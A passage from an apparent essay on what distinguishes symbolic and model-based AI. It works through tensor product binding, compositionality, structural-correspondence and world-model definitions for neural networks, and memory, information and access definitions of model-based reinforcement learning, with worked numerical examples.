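The test improves on the 2019 wording because people can apply it to a particular case and get an answer. But the answer depends on more than the token, as the photograph shows. A detective who pins photographs of suspects to a board and joins some of them with string is using each photograph as a name and the string as a relation, and can infer new links from old ones. The pixels are the same as before, so the system around the photographs must be what makes them symbols. The test assumes that tokens designate things, and how they come to do so is a separate dispute.

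### What "discrete" and "symbolic" add to each other

The 2019 list includes "symbolic" (not numeric) and "discrete" (not continuous) as separate properties, but its explanations are so brief that they are hard to tell apart. Two philosophical accounts of the difference between digital and analog help distinguish the two properties.

Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) sets out the conditions a collection of marks must meet to serve as a notation. Two of them concern only the marks. First, no mark may belong to two characters at once. Second, for any two characters, it must be possible in principle to determine that a given mark does not belong to at least one of them. Letters of the alphabet come close to meeting both conditions. A script in which every difference in the length of a line, however small, makes a different character would meet the first but not the second, because no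 measurement could rule out all the neighbouring characters.

John Haugeland, in *Analog and Analog* (1981), distinguished digital devices from analog ones by their ability to reliably write a token and read it back with complete success. Nobody can cut a board to exactly six feet, but a carpenter who only needs six feet give or take an inch can succeed completely. Digital devices work with tolerances of this sort.

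Such tolerances stop errors from accumulating. Suppose a circuit stores 0 as zero volts and 1 as five volts, and each copy disturbs the voltage by about 0.3 volts. If the circuit reads anything below 2.5 volts as 0 and writes a fresh zero, the disturbance is removed at every step. If it instead passes on the voltage it receives, the independent errors will typically add up to about three volts after 100 copies. A long chain of reasoning needs the same kind of protection, which is a good reason to want a model's symbols to be discrete.

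Something can be discrete without being a symbol. Each pixel in a digital photograph takes one of a limited number of values, and a computer can copy the file perfectly, but the photograph still fails the three-part test. A slide rule is nearly the opposite case. Its lengths vary continuously, but they designate quantities and combine by a rule to give new lengths that also designate quantities. On a scale ten centimetres long, a length of 3.01 cm stands for 2 and a length of 4.77 cm stands for 3. Laying them end to end gives 7.78 cm, which stands for 6. The lengths fail the test mainly because the result keeps no trace of its parts. The same 7.78 cm could have come from multiplying 1.5 by 4.

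"Not numeric" is a poor definition of "symbolic" because numerals are symbols too. The numeral 42 in a timetable stands for a number of minutes, consists of digits ordered by rules, and can be used in arithmetic to produce other numerals. van Bekkum and colleagues also depart from the 2019 wording, perhaps without intending to. They divide models into statistical and semantic ones, and count differential equations, which describe continuous change, as semantic. A differential equation is a discrete string of symbols about a continuous subject, so whether it counts as "discrete" depends on which of the two the word describes. They also class Bayesian networks as statistical, along with neural networks, whereas the 2019 list gave graphical models as an example of the model-based kind.

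A neural network on a computer is also discrete. If the computer stores each activation in 16 bits, the activation can take at most 65,536 values, and the processor handles all of them as patterns of 0s and 1s. Conversely, the railway program runs on transistors whose voltages vary continuously. Whether a system is discrete therefore depends on the level at which one describes it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn analyse a system at the level at which its states represent the world. They accept that a network could implement a Classical system, just as transistors do. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, similarly characterises the symbolic school as computing directly on the tokens that it takes to refer to things. A single bit of an activation usually refers to nothing that a user of the network would care about. If the network represents Dijon at all, it probably does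 so with a pattern across many activations, and the 16-bit storage does not determine whether such patterns fall into separate types.

### Binding roles to fillers with numbers

Smolensky began *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and it changed the debate more than any other reply. It used a mathematical construction to show how patterns of activation can represent who loves whom without a separate node for every thought.

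Smolensky treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves the girl", John fills the role of lover and the girl fills the role of loved one. (This leaves out the verb, which would need its own role.) Each filler and each role has its own vector, or list of numbers. A filler with vector f is bound to a role with vector r by multiplying each number in f by every number in r, which gives a grid called the tensor product f ⊗ r. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure.

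Let John be (1, 2) and the girl (3, 4), and let the lover role be (1, 1) and the loved role (1, −1). With a semicolon marking the start of a new row, the thought that John loves the girl looks like this:

- John as lover: (1, 2) ⊗ (1, 1) = [1, 1; 2, 2]
- the girl as loved: (3, 4) ⊗ (1, −1) = [3, −3; 4, −4]
- the sum of the two: [4, −2; 6, −2]

Both John's vector and the girl's can be recovered from the sum, although neither appears as one of its rows or columns. Multiplying each row by the lover vector entry by entry, adding the products within each row, and dividing by 2, the squared length of the lover vector, gives the lover. The top row gives (4 × 1 − 2 × 1)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (6 × 1 − 2 × 1)/2 = 2, so the lover is (1, 2), which is John's vector. The same procedure with the loved vector gives (3, 4), the girl's vector.

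This works because the two role vectors are at right angles, so reading out one role cancels whatever fills the other. Penn's lecture on the method, *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives two conditions under which recovery is possible. Either the role vectors are at right angles and have length one, or they are only linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), in which case the reading procedure has to be adapted.

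With two numbers per role, at most two roles can be independent. If a third role, such as the place, were added with the vector (1, 0), asking for the lover would return John plus half of whatever fills the place. The answers get gradually worse as more roles are added, which Smolensky regards as an advantage over a sudden breakdown.

In this scheme, a filler that is itself a structure with roles adds a dimension to the grid, so with ten numbers per role, each level of nesting makes the representation ten times larger. Adding several thoughts together in the same units can also make the result ambiguous. The sum of "John loves the girl" and "Ann loves Bob" is identical to the sum of "John loves Bob" and "Ann loves the girl", whatever vectors one chooses. Smolensky acknowledges this limit, using pairs of letters as an example. A network would have to keep the two thoughts apart in some other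 way, perhaps by giving each thought its own role.

Even so, the construction supplies the rival explanation that the argument from systematicity lacked. If a network can bind any filler to any role, and so can represent John loving the girl, it can also represent the girl loving John. It can turn the first representation into the second in a single step, by changing the signs in the right-hand column of [4, −2; 6, −2] to give [4, 2; 6, 2], the grid for "the girl loves John". The same change swaps the roles of any two fillers, because it turns the lover vector into the loved vector and vice versa. This is the counterpart of the operation that takes r(p1,p2) to r(p2,p1), but it works on continuous quantities and does not require taking the representation apart first.

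### Two kinds of compositionality

Whether the grid counts as a symbol structure depends on what it means for a representation to have parts. *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989) distinguishes two meanings. A representation is concatenatively compositional if it physically contains a token of each of its constituents, as "P&Q" contains a "P". It is functionally compositional if there are general and reliable procedures for building it from its constituents and recovering them from it.

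van Gelder illustrates the difference with Gödel numbering, a method from logic for encoding formulas as whole numbers. Suppose the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the sentence P has the number 5. The code for "not P" is then

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

Factoring 1944 into primes recovers the 3 and the 5 as exponents, and no other formula has the same code. But the written numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5, so the code represents a structure without having it. The slide rule doesn't meet even the weaker standard that the parts be recoverable, because nobody can tell from 7.78 cm which lengths were added.

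On these definitions, tensor products are functionally compositional but not concatenative. Van Gelder calls a scheme symbolic only if it is concatenative and its basic tokens fall into distinct, digitally separable types, so he concludes that a network can have compositional representations that are not symbolic. If he is right, being compositional and being symbolic are separate properties on the list of six, and the systematicity argument supports only compositionality.

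One way to defend the Classical position is to insist on concatenation, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did when they required the parts of a symbol structure to correspond to real physical parts that cause the system's behaviour. This response has some force against Gödel numbers, because a machine would have to factor 1944 before it could use the "not" encoded in it. It is weaker against tensor products, because a simple operation on the whole grid can exchange two roles directly.

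Alternatively, they can say that concatenation was never essential, and that a network with roles, fillers and operations on them is a symbol system in an unfamiliar medium. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, sets out the dilemma this creates for connectionists. They have no adequate theory of the mind if their networks cannot explain systematicity, and no alternative to a language of thought if the networks explain it by implementing one.

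Smolensky wants to avoid both outcomes. He thinks symbolic descriptions of a network's states can be useful and accurate, even though the network works by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel and only approximates applying rules. He compares this to particle physics, in which a discrete set of particle species is embedded in a continuous space of states. He thinks a Classical program would be just as brittle running on a network as on an ordinary computer.

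The two positions imply different errors. A system that applies a rule to the form of an expression should treat John and the girl exactly as it treats any other pair. If the rule only approximately describes what the system does, the system should sometimes fail on unusual fillers or deep nesting.

### Symbols for whom

Adam Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind argue instead in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a symbol's meaning comes from convention, and that something is a symbol only for those who take part in the convention. To tell whether a token is a symbol, one has to look at what its user does with it, because examining its shape or how it combines with other tokens isn't enough. For instance, the user may be able to learn a new convention, propose one, or change the meaning of an old one when there is reason to, and these abilities come in degrees.

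This account fits the detective's photographs, which became symbols through use. It also reverses the usual classification. In the railway program, "Dijon" is certainly a symbol for the staff who read the screen. But the program only moves the token according to fixed rules and takes no part in any agreement about its meaning, so the token may not be a symbol for the program. A neural network that learned to use names in conversation, and to adjust when a speaker redefined one, would have a better claim to using symbols, whatever its activations looked like. Santoro and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers aim for symbolic behaviour and worry less about building in symbolic machinery.

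An objection from Harnad's much older *The Symbol Grounding Problem* applies here. Behaviour that can be interpreted as following a rule need not result from one. A thermostat acts as if it followed the instruction "turn on the heating below 18 degrees", but it contains no such instruction and no parts that it could rearrange into a different one. For Harnad, a system is symbolic only if it represents its rules explicitly, manipulates them according to their form, and does so systematically. He argues that loosening these criteria turns "symbolic" into a metaphor.

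The objection is fair if the aim is to describe a mechanism, as it was for Newell and Simon. Santoro and colleagues instead ask what a system can do with symbols, so their criterion is close to Pearl's and Darwiche's, which also judge a representation by the performance it supports. Under this criterion, a network with no visible symbols may still have a model, but its fluent use of symbols doesn't imply that an engineer will find anything inside it to read or edit.

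## The view that a model mirrors the structure of its subject

Many philosophers and psychologists would say that something is a model of a railway if the relations among its parts match the relations among the stations. Van Harmelen and ten Teije called this property "homologous". The parts can be symbols, pulleys, brain cells or activations in a neural network, so an engineer trying to find a model inside a network could look for this matching structure.

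The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave an early and influential statement of this view in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), where he defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to that of the process it imitates. One of his examples is Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that combines oscillations of various frequencies. The combined oscillation closely follows the height of the tide at a given place, though the machine looks nothing like the sea. To use such a machine, somebody translates the outside process into positions of gears, the machine moves to new positions, and somebody translates those back into a prediction.

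Craik suggested that brains work in the same way. An animal that has a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to dangers before they arise, just as an engineer can reject a weak bridge without sending a train over it. Craik accepted that every working model fails at some point because it differs from the thing it imitates. A definition therefore has to specify which relations the model must share with its subject.

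### Six rooms and three zones

Mathematicians make the idea precise with a homomorphism, a map from one system to another that preserves chosen relations or transitions. The map may merge details. If it merges nothing and also preserves the relations in the opposite direction, it is an isomorphism.

Suppose a robot moves clockwise around a ring of six rooms, going from room 6 back to room 1. A programmer gives it a model with only three states, by merging opposite rooms:

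- red: rooms 1 and 4
- green: rooms 2 and 5
- blue: rooms 3 and 6

Write next(r) for the room after r and f(r) for the zone that r belongs to. The map f is a homomorphism if there is a rule next′ for zones such that, for every room r,

f(next(r)) = next′(f(r))

In words, taking a step and then looking up the zone gives the same zone as looking up the zone first and then taking a step in the model. In this model, green follows red, blue follows green and red follows blue. Rooms 1 and 4 both lead to green rooms, rooms 2 and 5 to blue ones, and rooms 3 and 6 to red ones, so the model represents all six transitions with three.

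The model can predict the colour of the room a robot will be in 100 steps after starting in room 1. In the model, 100 steps make 33 circuits of the three zones plus one more step, which ends at green. The robot actually ends up in room 5, which is green. But the model can't distinguish room 5 from room 2, and in the model three steps return the robot to the start, when they actually take it to the opposite side of the ring.

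The map would fail if it merged neighbouring rooms. If the zones were rooms 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, a step from room 1 would stay in the same zone while a step from room 2 would leave it. The zone would no longer determine the next zone, so no rule next′ could exist. The same merging would work for a robot that always moved two rooms at a time, because rooms 1 and 2 would both lead to zone 3–4. Whether a model mirrors the ring therefore depends on which moves it is supposed to preserve.

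Philosophers often use a stricter condition. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from the parts of the representation, called vehicles, and maps them to things in the world. A relation V on the vehicles corresponds to a relation H in the world if, for all vehicles vᵢ and vⱼ,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

The double arrow means that each relation must hold exactly when the other does. The three-zone model fails this condition if its subject is the individual rooms, because green follows red but room 5 does not follow room 1. A function also can't map "red" to two rooms at once. The model meets the condition if its subject is the three pairs of opposite rooms. So even for six rooms, whether the model meets it depends on what one takes the model to be about.

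### Newman's objection

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that people know only the structure of the physical world, pointing out that matching structure is very easy to find. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough*, quotes the theorem behind the objection, which is that the members of any collection stand in relations that have any structure one chooses, as long as the collection has the right number of members.

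A teaspoon, a stamp and a shoe can mirror the three zones perfectly. The teaspoon stands for red, the stamp for green and the shoe for blue, and a relation R leads from the teaspoon to the stamp, from the stamp to the shoe and from the shoe to the teaspoon, and holds in no other case. Any three objects would do, because mathematically a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting pairs of an object with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations on them, which include every possible way of drawing arrows between three zones.

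By this standard, a neural network layer with thousands of units would contain a model of almost anything. Shea gives the example of the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London, which under some mapping already corresponded to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before the Survey of India mapped them. The survey was still a major achievement because it produced a correspondence that people could use.

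The objection is strongest against the claim that *some* relation or other has the right structure. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* argues that Russell's view also has a reading on which structural knowledge is far from trivial, since it concerns how the relations between objects are structured, though not which objects those are. A defender of structural models likewise needs to say which relations count, for example by requiring that the system use them or that the map be simple.

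### Relations that a system uses

Shea requires the relation V, inside the system, to make a systematic difference to later processing, and the relation H, outside it, to matter for the system's task. The correspondence between V and H must also help explain how the system succeeds at the task.

Vervet monkeys show how a correspondence can fail these conditions. They have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes, so by Newman's theorem some relation on the three calls mirrors this order. The calls carry information about predators, but a monkey that hears the eagle call reacts to it without using any relation between it and the other two.

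The standard positive example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region containing "place cells", each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for nearby locations tend to activate one another, though the cells are not laid out like a map. While a rat rests, its place cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes, and some of these sequences match a route the rat is about to take. Shea supposes that the rat compares several sequences leading to food and follows the shortest. If so, activation between cells stands in for distance between places, and the rat gets to its food efficiently because the two correspond.

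This proposal can be tested. If a system uses a correspondence, it should do worse at its task when the match is weakened and better when the match is strengthened. The railway program passes this test because wrongly linking two distant stations would make it produce bad routes. The equivalent experiment on a neural network is to intervene on its activations to change how its internal states relate to one another.

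Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a network's states might match the world only because they match some other structure, such as patterns in text, and that this other match might explain the network's success. The correspondence with the world would then be a by-product, even though it isn't a coincidence.

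### A simple map from network to world

Researchers who study neural networks often can't say in advance which relations a network uses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a definition that they can apply to a network's activations. The definition limits how complicated the map between the network and the world can be.

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a living room. The room is the world W, and a camera turns it into an image, so the camera is a function α from the world to the network's input. The network's early layers, f₁, turn the image into activations, and its later layers, f₂, turn the activations into commands for the motors. The candidate model M is the robot's position on a floor plan. Let φ be the function that gives this position for any state of the room. The activations contain a world model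 if there is a function g that reads the same position from them:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

Both φ and g must belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher chooses beforehand. Often g is linear, as in a linear probe. For φ, which starts from the real world, "simple" may have to mean that a person can understand it and judge the answer. Without these limits, a researcher could pick any g, define φ to match its output, and call the result a model.

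The limits don't remove Newman's problem completely. In a layer with many units, the activations for 1,000 examples can be linearly independent, and a weighted sum of the units can then fit any labels, including random ones. Testing the probe on fresh examples guards against this.

Under this definition, whether a system has a model depends on its internal structure, regardless of how well it performs. Li and colleagues note that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it would be unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Pearl and Darwiche might well agree, but their reason would be that the table can't answer new questions.

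### Ruling out trivial cases

A network may satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. Suppose a network receives the robot's location in the ring as six numbers, with a 1 for the current room and a 0 for each other room. A weighted sum of these numbers gives the zone, so finding the zone in the activations doesn't show that the network learned it. If the network instead receives a long list of clockwise and anticlockwise moves, it has to keep a running count that wraps around, which a weighted sum can't do.

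This condition is harder to meet than it looks because the data may already contain the structure. Statistics on which words occur near one another contain a rough linear model of some facts about geography and society, so a probe that reads such facts from a language model may be detecting something that was already in the data. Similarly, a theorem by Floris Takens implies that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the state of a system with n dimensions. A network that receives a window of readings may therefore appear to have discovered the hidden system when the window already contained it.

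Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output. If the network's task is to name the robot's zone, its representation of zones isn't emergent, because the output already gives the zone. Suppose instead that a bell rings in the red rooms and the network only has to predict, after each move, whether the robot can hear it. The output doesn't distinguish green from blue, so a representation of all three zones would be emergent.

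Finally, a *causal* world model affects what the network does. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues described a network that had learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when they fixed this neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. Li and colleagues count the neuron as a small model of the reviewer's state of mind. It only partly determines the output, since the next character doesn't depend on mood alone. They think a model that completely determines the output is possible for small artificial tasks but unlikely in something like ChatGPT.

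Li and colleagues describe a world model as a kind of "homomorphic image" of the process behind the data, but their conditions don't require it to preserve transitions. A network that tracked the zones 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 could meet those conditions, even though the zones don't determine where a single step leads. The definition concerns the current state of the world, and they deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work.

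### Beliefs and the effects of actions

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires considerably more. It defines a world model as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, built with limited computing resources. Since an agent usually can't observe the whole state, the model must estimate the hidden parts, update those estimates as observations arrive, and predict the effects of actions.

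The ring of rooms shows what this involves. Suppose the robot starts with no idea where it is, so each room has a probability of 1/6. It hears the bell, which rings only in rooms 1 and 4, and each of these now has a probability of 1/2. It tries to move one room clockwise, but its wheels slip one time in ten. Rooms 2 and 5 now have a probability of 45% each, and rooms 1 and 4 have 5% each. The robot hears no bell, which rules out rooms 1 and 4, so it must be in room 2 or room 5, with equal probability. The general rule for such an update is

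b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where b(s) is the old belief that the state is s, P gives the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and O gives the chance of observing o in s′. The symbol ∝ means that the results have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. Nothing in this setup will ever tell the robot whether it is in room 2 or room 5, so the three-zone model loses nothing that matters for predicting the bell.

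The sentiment neuron meets the 2025 definition but not the 2026 one, because it represents one aspect of the reviewer's state but doesn't predict how any action would change that state. Realistic video generators can also fall short of the 2026 definition. They may produce convincing footage but fail to keep track of hidden objects or to predict the effects of an intervention correctly, which makes them unreliable for controlling a robot.

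Conversely, a network could meet the 2026 definition but seem trivial under the 2025 conditions. Suppose engineers train a network to compute the robot's new belief from its old belief, its action and its observation. The network would handle hidden states and actions correctly, but the new belief would not be emergent because the network was trained to produce it. Li and colleagues also note that systems that researchers call "world models" do not necessarily contain a world model in their sense.

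These differences partly reflect different purposes. Li and colleagues want to know whether an existing network has learned a model without being designed to, while the Shanghai team wants to specify what engineers should build. The Shanghai team also wants a world model to handle every kind of sensory data, which would exclude most systems that researchers now call world models. Someone who reports that a network has a world model may mean anything from information about the present state that can be read from the network to a full simulator.

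### Format or content

*Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2022) describes the leading philosophical view as holding that a model is a structural representation, and so differs from other representations in its format. The paper rejects this view and defends an alternative, suggested by work in AI, that a model is distinguished by what it represents.

An agent could store the ring of zones as three lights wired in a circle, each of which switches on the next, or as the sentences "Green follows red", "Blue follows green" and "Red follows blue". Only the lights resemble the ring in an obvious way, but a suitable program could plan equally well with either. If both count as models, it seems to be because both represent how the environment changes. The reinforcement learning definition of a model also doesn't require a particular form.

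A supporter of the structural view can reply that the sentences also have the right structure. Two colours are related when one sentence names them in a certain order, and the planning program responds systematically to that relation, so the sentences meet Shea's conditions. But this reply may make the conditions too easy to meet, because if three sentences qualify, so might almost any program whose internal states change as the world changes.

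Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, examines this worry in detail and compares five definitions of structural representation. Each one adds a requirement, and for each Artiga finds a biological mechanism that seems to meet it:

| Requirement | Mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|
| A correspondence explains why using the individual states works | A cricket's on–off cell for detecting bats |
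| The system also uses relations between the states | A bee's learned association between a colour and nectar |
| Some component responds to those relations | Brain cells that fire in time with each other for features of the same object |
| The system performs several kinds of mathematical operation | An insect's comparison of a remembered view with the current one |
| The system can work without current input from the subject | A rat's use of place cells to plan a route |

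The cricket's cell shows why the loosest definition is too weak. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when a bat is calling. If an injection raised that ratio to 100, the cricket would escape just as well, because it relies on each state of the cell separately and not on the ratio between them. The bee does rely on a relation, because its association of a colour with nectar is useful only if the two occur together. But its mechanism might consist of only two connected detectors, which is not what people usually mean by an inner map.

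The stricter definitions exclude such cases, but Artiga suspects that most of the explanation then comes from the added requirements. Planning a route without current input would be impressive whether or not one emphasised structural correspondence. A system can also meet some of the requirements without meeting the others. A body clock can keep time for days without light, yet it may only be detecting the time of day. Artiga concludes that supporters still have to show that using a correspondence is what matters, and that the features in the stricter definitions belong together.

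Artiga criticizes the claim that structure makes something a clear case of representation, but the criticism also applies to using "homologous" as the mark of a model-based system. On the looser definitions, a fitted function that has learned one useful association would qualify. The rat's map seems different because the rat can mentally run through routes it isn't currently taking, which is what Craik meant by trying out alternatives. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a thesis that builds on Craik, combines structural similarity with a second condition and treats prediction as the core function of such models. This brings the structural view closer to Pearl's and Darwiche's, because a model must then be able to produce answers as well as resemble its subject.

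## The view that the difference lies in what a learning algorithm stores and uses

In reinforcement learning, "model-based" describes an algorithm that has a predictor of its environment, in whatever form, and uses it. Researchers have defined this formally in several ways, and some simple algorithms count as model-based under one definition but not another. The distinction is therefore not always easy to apply, although this version of it looks like the easiest because a programmer can check the code.

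### Two ways to learn from the same experience

A reinforcement learning problem has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′. Each step brings a reward r. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore give an example in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives 7 units of reward and lands in state 15. There it takes action 1, loses 4 units and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time it receives 5 units and lands in state 44.

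The agent wants a policy that brings as much reward as possible in the long run. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in s′. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that knows Q can act well without looking ahead, by choosing the action with the highest value.

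A model-based algorithm first estimates the probabilities and rewards. In the example, action 2 in state 65 has led once to state 15 and once to state 44, so the algorithm gives each outcome a probability of ½ and estimates an average reward of 6. It then plans, for instance by applying the equation for Q repeatedly until the values stop changing.

Q-learning, the best-known model-free algorithm, skips the estimates and adjusts Q after each step:

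Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

If all values start at 0 and the learning rate α is ½, the first reward of 7 raises Q(65, 2) to 3.5. The later reward of 5 raises it to 4.25, and the algorithm can then discard both steps.

Suppose the agent now learns that action 2 in state 65 always leads to state 44. The model-based algorithm can correct its estimate and plan again, whereas the number 4.25 doesn't record which states contributed to it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) emphasises another advantage of a model, that it can be reused for new tasks in the same environment.

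### Definition by memory

With S states and A actions, a full transition table has S²A entries, one for every combination of state, action and next state, while a table of Q-values has only SA. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, the transition table has 10 million entries and the Q-table has 10,000. Chen and colleagues follow a convention in the theory of reinforcement learning and call an algorithm model-free if it needs substantially less memory than a full model, however much experience it has had. The last condition rules out an algorithm that saves every step, because it would eventually use more memory than the transition table.

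With this definition, theorists can ask whether saving memory slows learning. They often measure learning by regret, the reward an agent loses by not having followed the best policy from the start. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin et al., 2018) proved that a version of Q-learning comes within a factor of √H of the best possible regret bound, where H is the number of steps in an episode (a factor of ten for 100-step episodes).

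*Almost Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Reference-Advantage Decomposition* (Zhang, Zhou and Ji, 2020) removed the factor. Q-learning wastes data because it combines its early observations with early, inaccurate values, so only roughly the latest 1/H of them are useful. The paper's algorithm learns fairly accurate reference values and then fixes them, so it can use all its data to estimate the part of Q that depends on them and needs recent data only for a small correction. The guarantee holds once the agent has enough experience. Chen and colleagues report that model-based algorithms can be optimal even when data are very scarce, and that nobody knows whether a model-free algorithm can match them for every amount of data and keep its memory advantage. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists memory of order SA among its algorithm's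 merits.

If every action has one certain outcome, the memory test can oddly classify an algorithm as model-free even though it plans with a complete model. The agent can store this model as a list with one next state for each state and action. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, the list has 10,000 entries, which is as many as the Q-table and fewer than a threshold of S²A. One could reply that the algorithm is model-based because the list is the full model of such an environment, but then the label depends on what the programmer assumed about the environment.

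The test is also of little use for agents with neural networks, because a network's size has no fixed relation to the number of states. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) make this objection in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* and propose a different definition.

### Definition by information

Sun and colleagues ask how an algorithm gets to see a state. Let G be a set of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state and action. They might be candidate value functions or candidate policies. An algorithm is model-free using G if it has access to a state x only through the list

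Φ(x) = [g(x, a)] for every g in G and every action a

A model-free agent playing a video game would therefore have access only to the scores that the candidate functions give the screen, never to the screen itself. The definition covers Q-learning, policy search and even methods that adjust a network's weights by gradients, since an algorithm can work out a gradient by comparing the scores from two nearly identical settings of the weights.

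Using this definition, Sun and colleagues prove that model-based algorithms can learn exponentially faster than model-free ones. Their construction works like a lock with d switches, which the agent sets one at a time to +1 or −1. A final transition then changes every switch that doesn't match a secret combination to 2. The reward is 1 if no switch shows a 2, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the secret combination is (+1, −1, −1) and the agent tries (+1, +1, −1). The lock then shows (+1, 2, −1). An agent that knows how such locks work can tell that only the second switch was wrong and will open the lock on its next attempt.

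Now let G contain the optimal value function for each possible combination and nothing else. Each function gives a final state the value 1 if it contains no 2 and 0 if it does, so a model-free agent cannot distinguish (+1, 2, −1) from (2, 2, 2). Before the final step, the agent can tell from the scores which settings it has made, but it learns nothing about the secret combination. It can only try combinations one at a time, and 20 switches allow more than a million of them.

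The theorem states this for episodes of H = d + 2 steps:

- A model-based algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, in a number of attempts that is polynomial in H, 1/ε and log(1/δ).
- For any model-free algorithm whose number of attempts grows more slowly than 2^H, there is a lock in the family on which, with probability at least 1/3, its final policy falls more than ½ short of the best.

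Since the highest possible reward is 1, falling short by ½ is a serious failure.

Sun and colleagues point out that the two algorithms start with unequal assumptions. The model-based algorithm receives a set of models that includes the true one, while the model-free algorithm receives only a set of value functions that includes the right one. The first assumption can be much stronger, because a correct model determines the values, but different models can produce the same values. In the lock example, the set of models given to the model-based agent in effect included the meaning of a 2.

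The result also depends on G being small. Sun and colleagues show that the obstacle disappears if G also includes value functions for other goals, such as keeping the seventh switch from showing a 2. The agent can then tell from the scores what every switch shows, and the number of attempts no longer grows with the number of switches. The model-free agent does badly because it observes the world only through values for a single goal.

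At the other extreme, G contains every possible function of states and actions, which is the usual assumption when an algorithm keeps a table. For each state, G then includes a function that equals 1 in that state and 0 in all others. The agent can identify its state by checking which of these functions equals 1, so the definition restricts nothing, and even an algorithm that counts transitions and plans with them would qualify as model-free. The information test therefore can't separate model-based from model-free algorithms in small, tabular environments, which are the ones theorists designed the memory test for.

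### Definition by access

Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, focus instead on which actions an agent can try in which situations, and in what order. They define a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics, meaning that the agent can return to the same situation and try another action. A simulator allows this, whereas a real robot has to continue from wherever it ends up. The definition applies whether a programmer supplied the model or the agent learned it.

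They also require a reinforcement learner to store its solution, as a policy or value function for the whole environment. A planner works out what to do near its current state and then discards the result. Model-based reinforcement learning combines a model with a stored solution, as AlphaZero does. The Atari planner IW(1), which tries out moves in the emulator, has a model by this definition but isn't a reinforcement learner.

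An agent may also have reversible access without using it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that many widely used algorithms train in a simulator but treat it as part of the environment and do not plan in it, and that researchers still call them model-free. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) uses "model-based" more narrowly, for methods that address problems where an accurate or nearly accurate model is available from the start. By that definition, an agent that starts without a model and learns one from experience would be model-free.

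The three formal definitions classify four simple algorithms as follows, assuming an environment small enough for tables:

| Algorithm | Memory | Information | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Model-free | Model-free | Model-free |
| Planning with a full transition table | Model-based | Model-free | Model-based |
| Planning with a list of certain outcomes | Model-free, if the threshold is S²A | Model-free | Model-based |
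| Q-learning with a record of every past step | Model-based | Model-free | Borderline |

The last row is borderline because many model-free agents store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Moerland and colleagues regard the buffer as a kind of transition model that keeps the raw data instead of summarising them, and they call the line between the two approaches thin.

### When the rules are simpler than the values

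Theorists have also compared how complex the representations of a model and a value function must be. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) begins with an example with a row of n lights. Each action flips two lights of the agent's choice, and the agent gets a reward when all n lights are off.

The rules are easy to compute, because whether a light changes depends only on whether the agent chose it. The value function is harder to compute because it depends on whether the number of lit lights is even. Flipping two lights never changes whether that number is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward if it is even but not if it is odd. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute the rules, but they can't compute whether the number is even if their depth stays fixed and their size grows only polynomially as the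 row gets longer. Zhu and colleagues prove the same gap for a broader class of environments.

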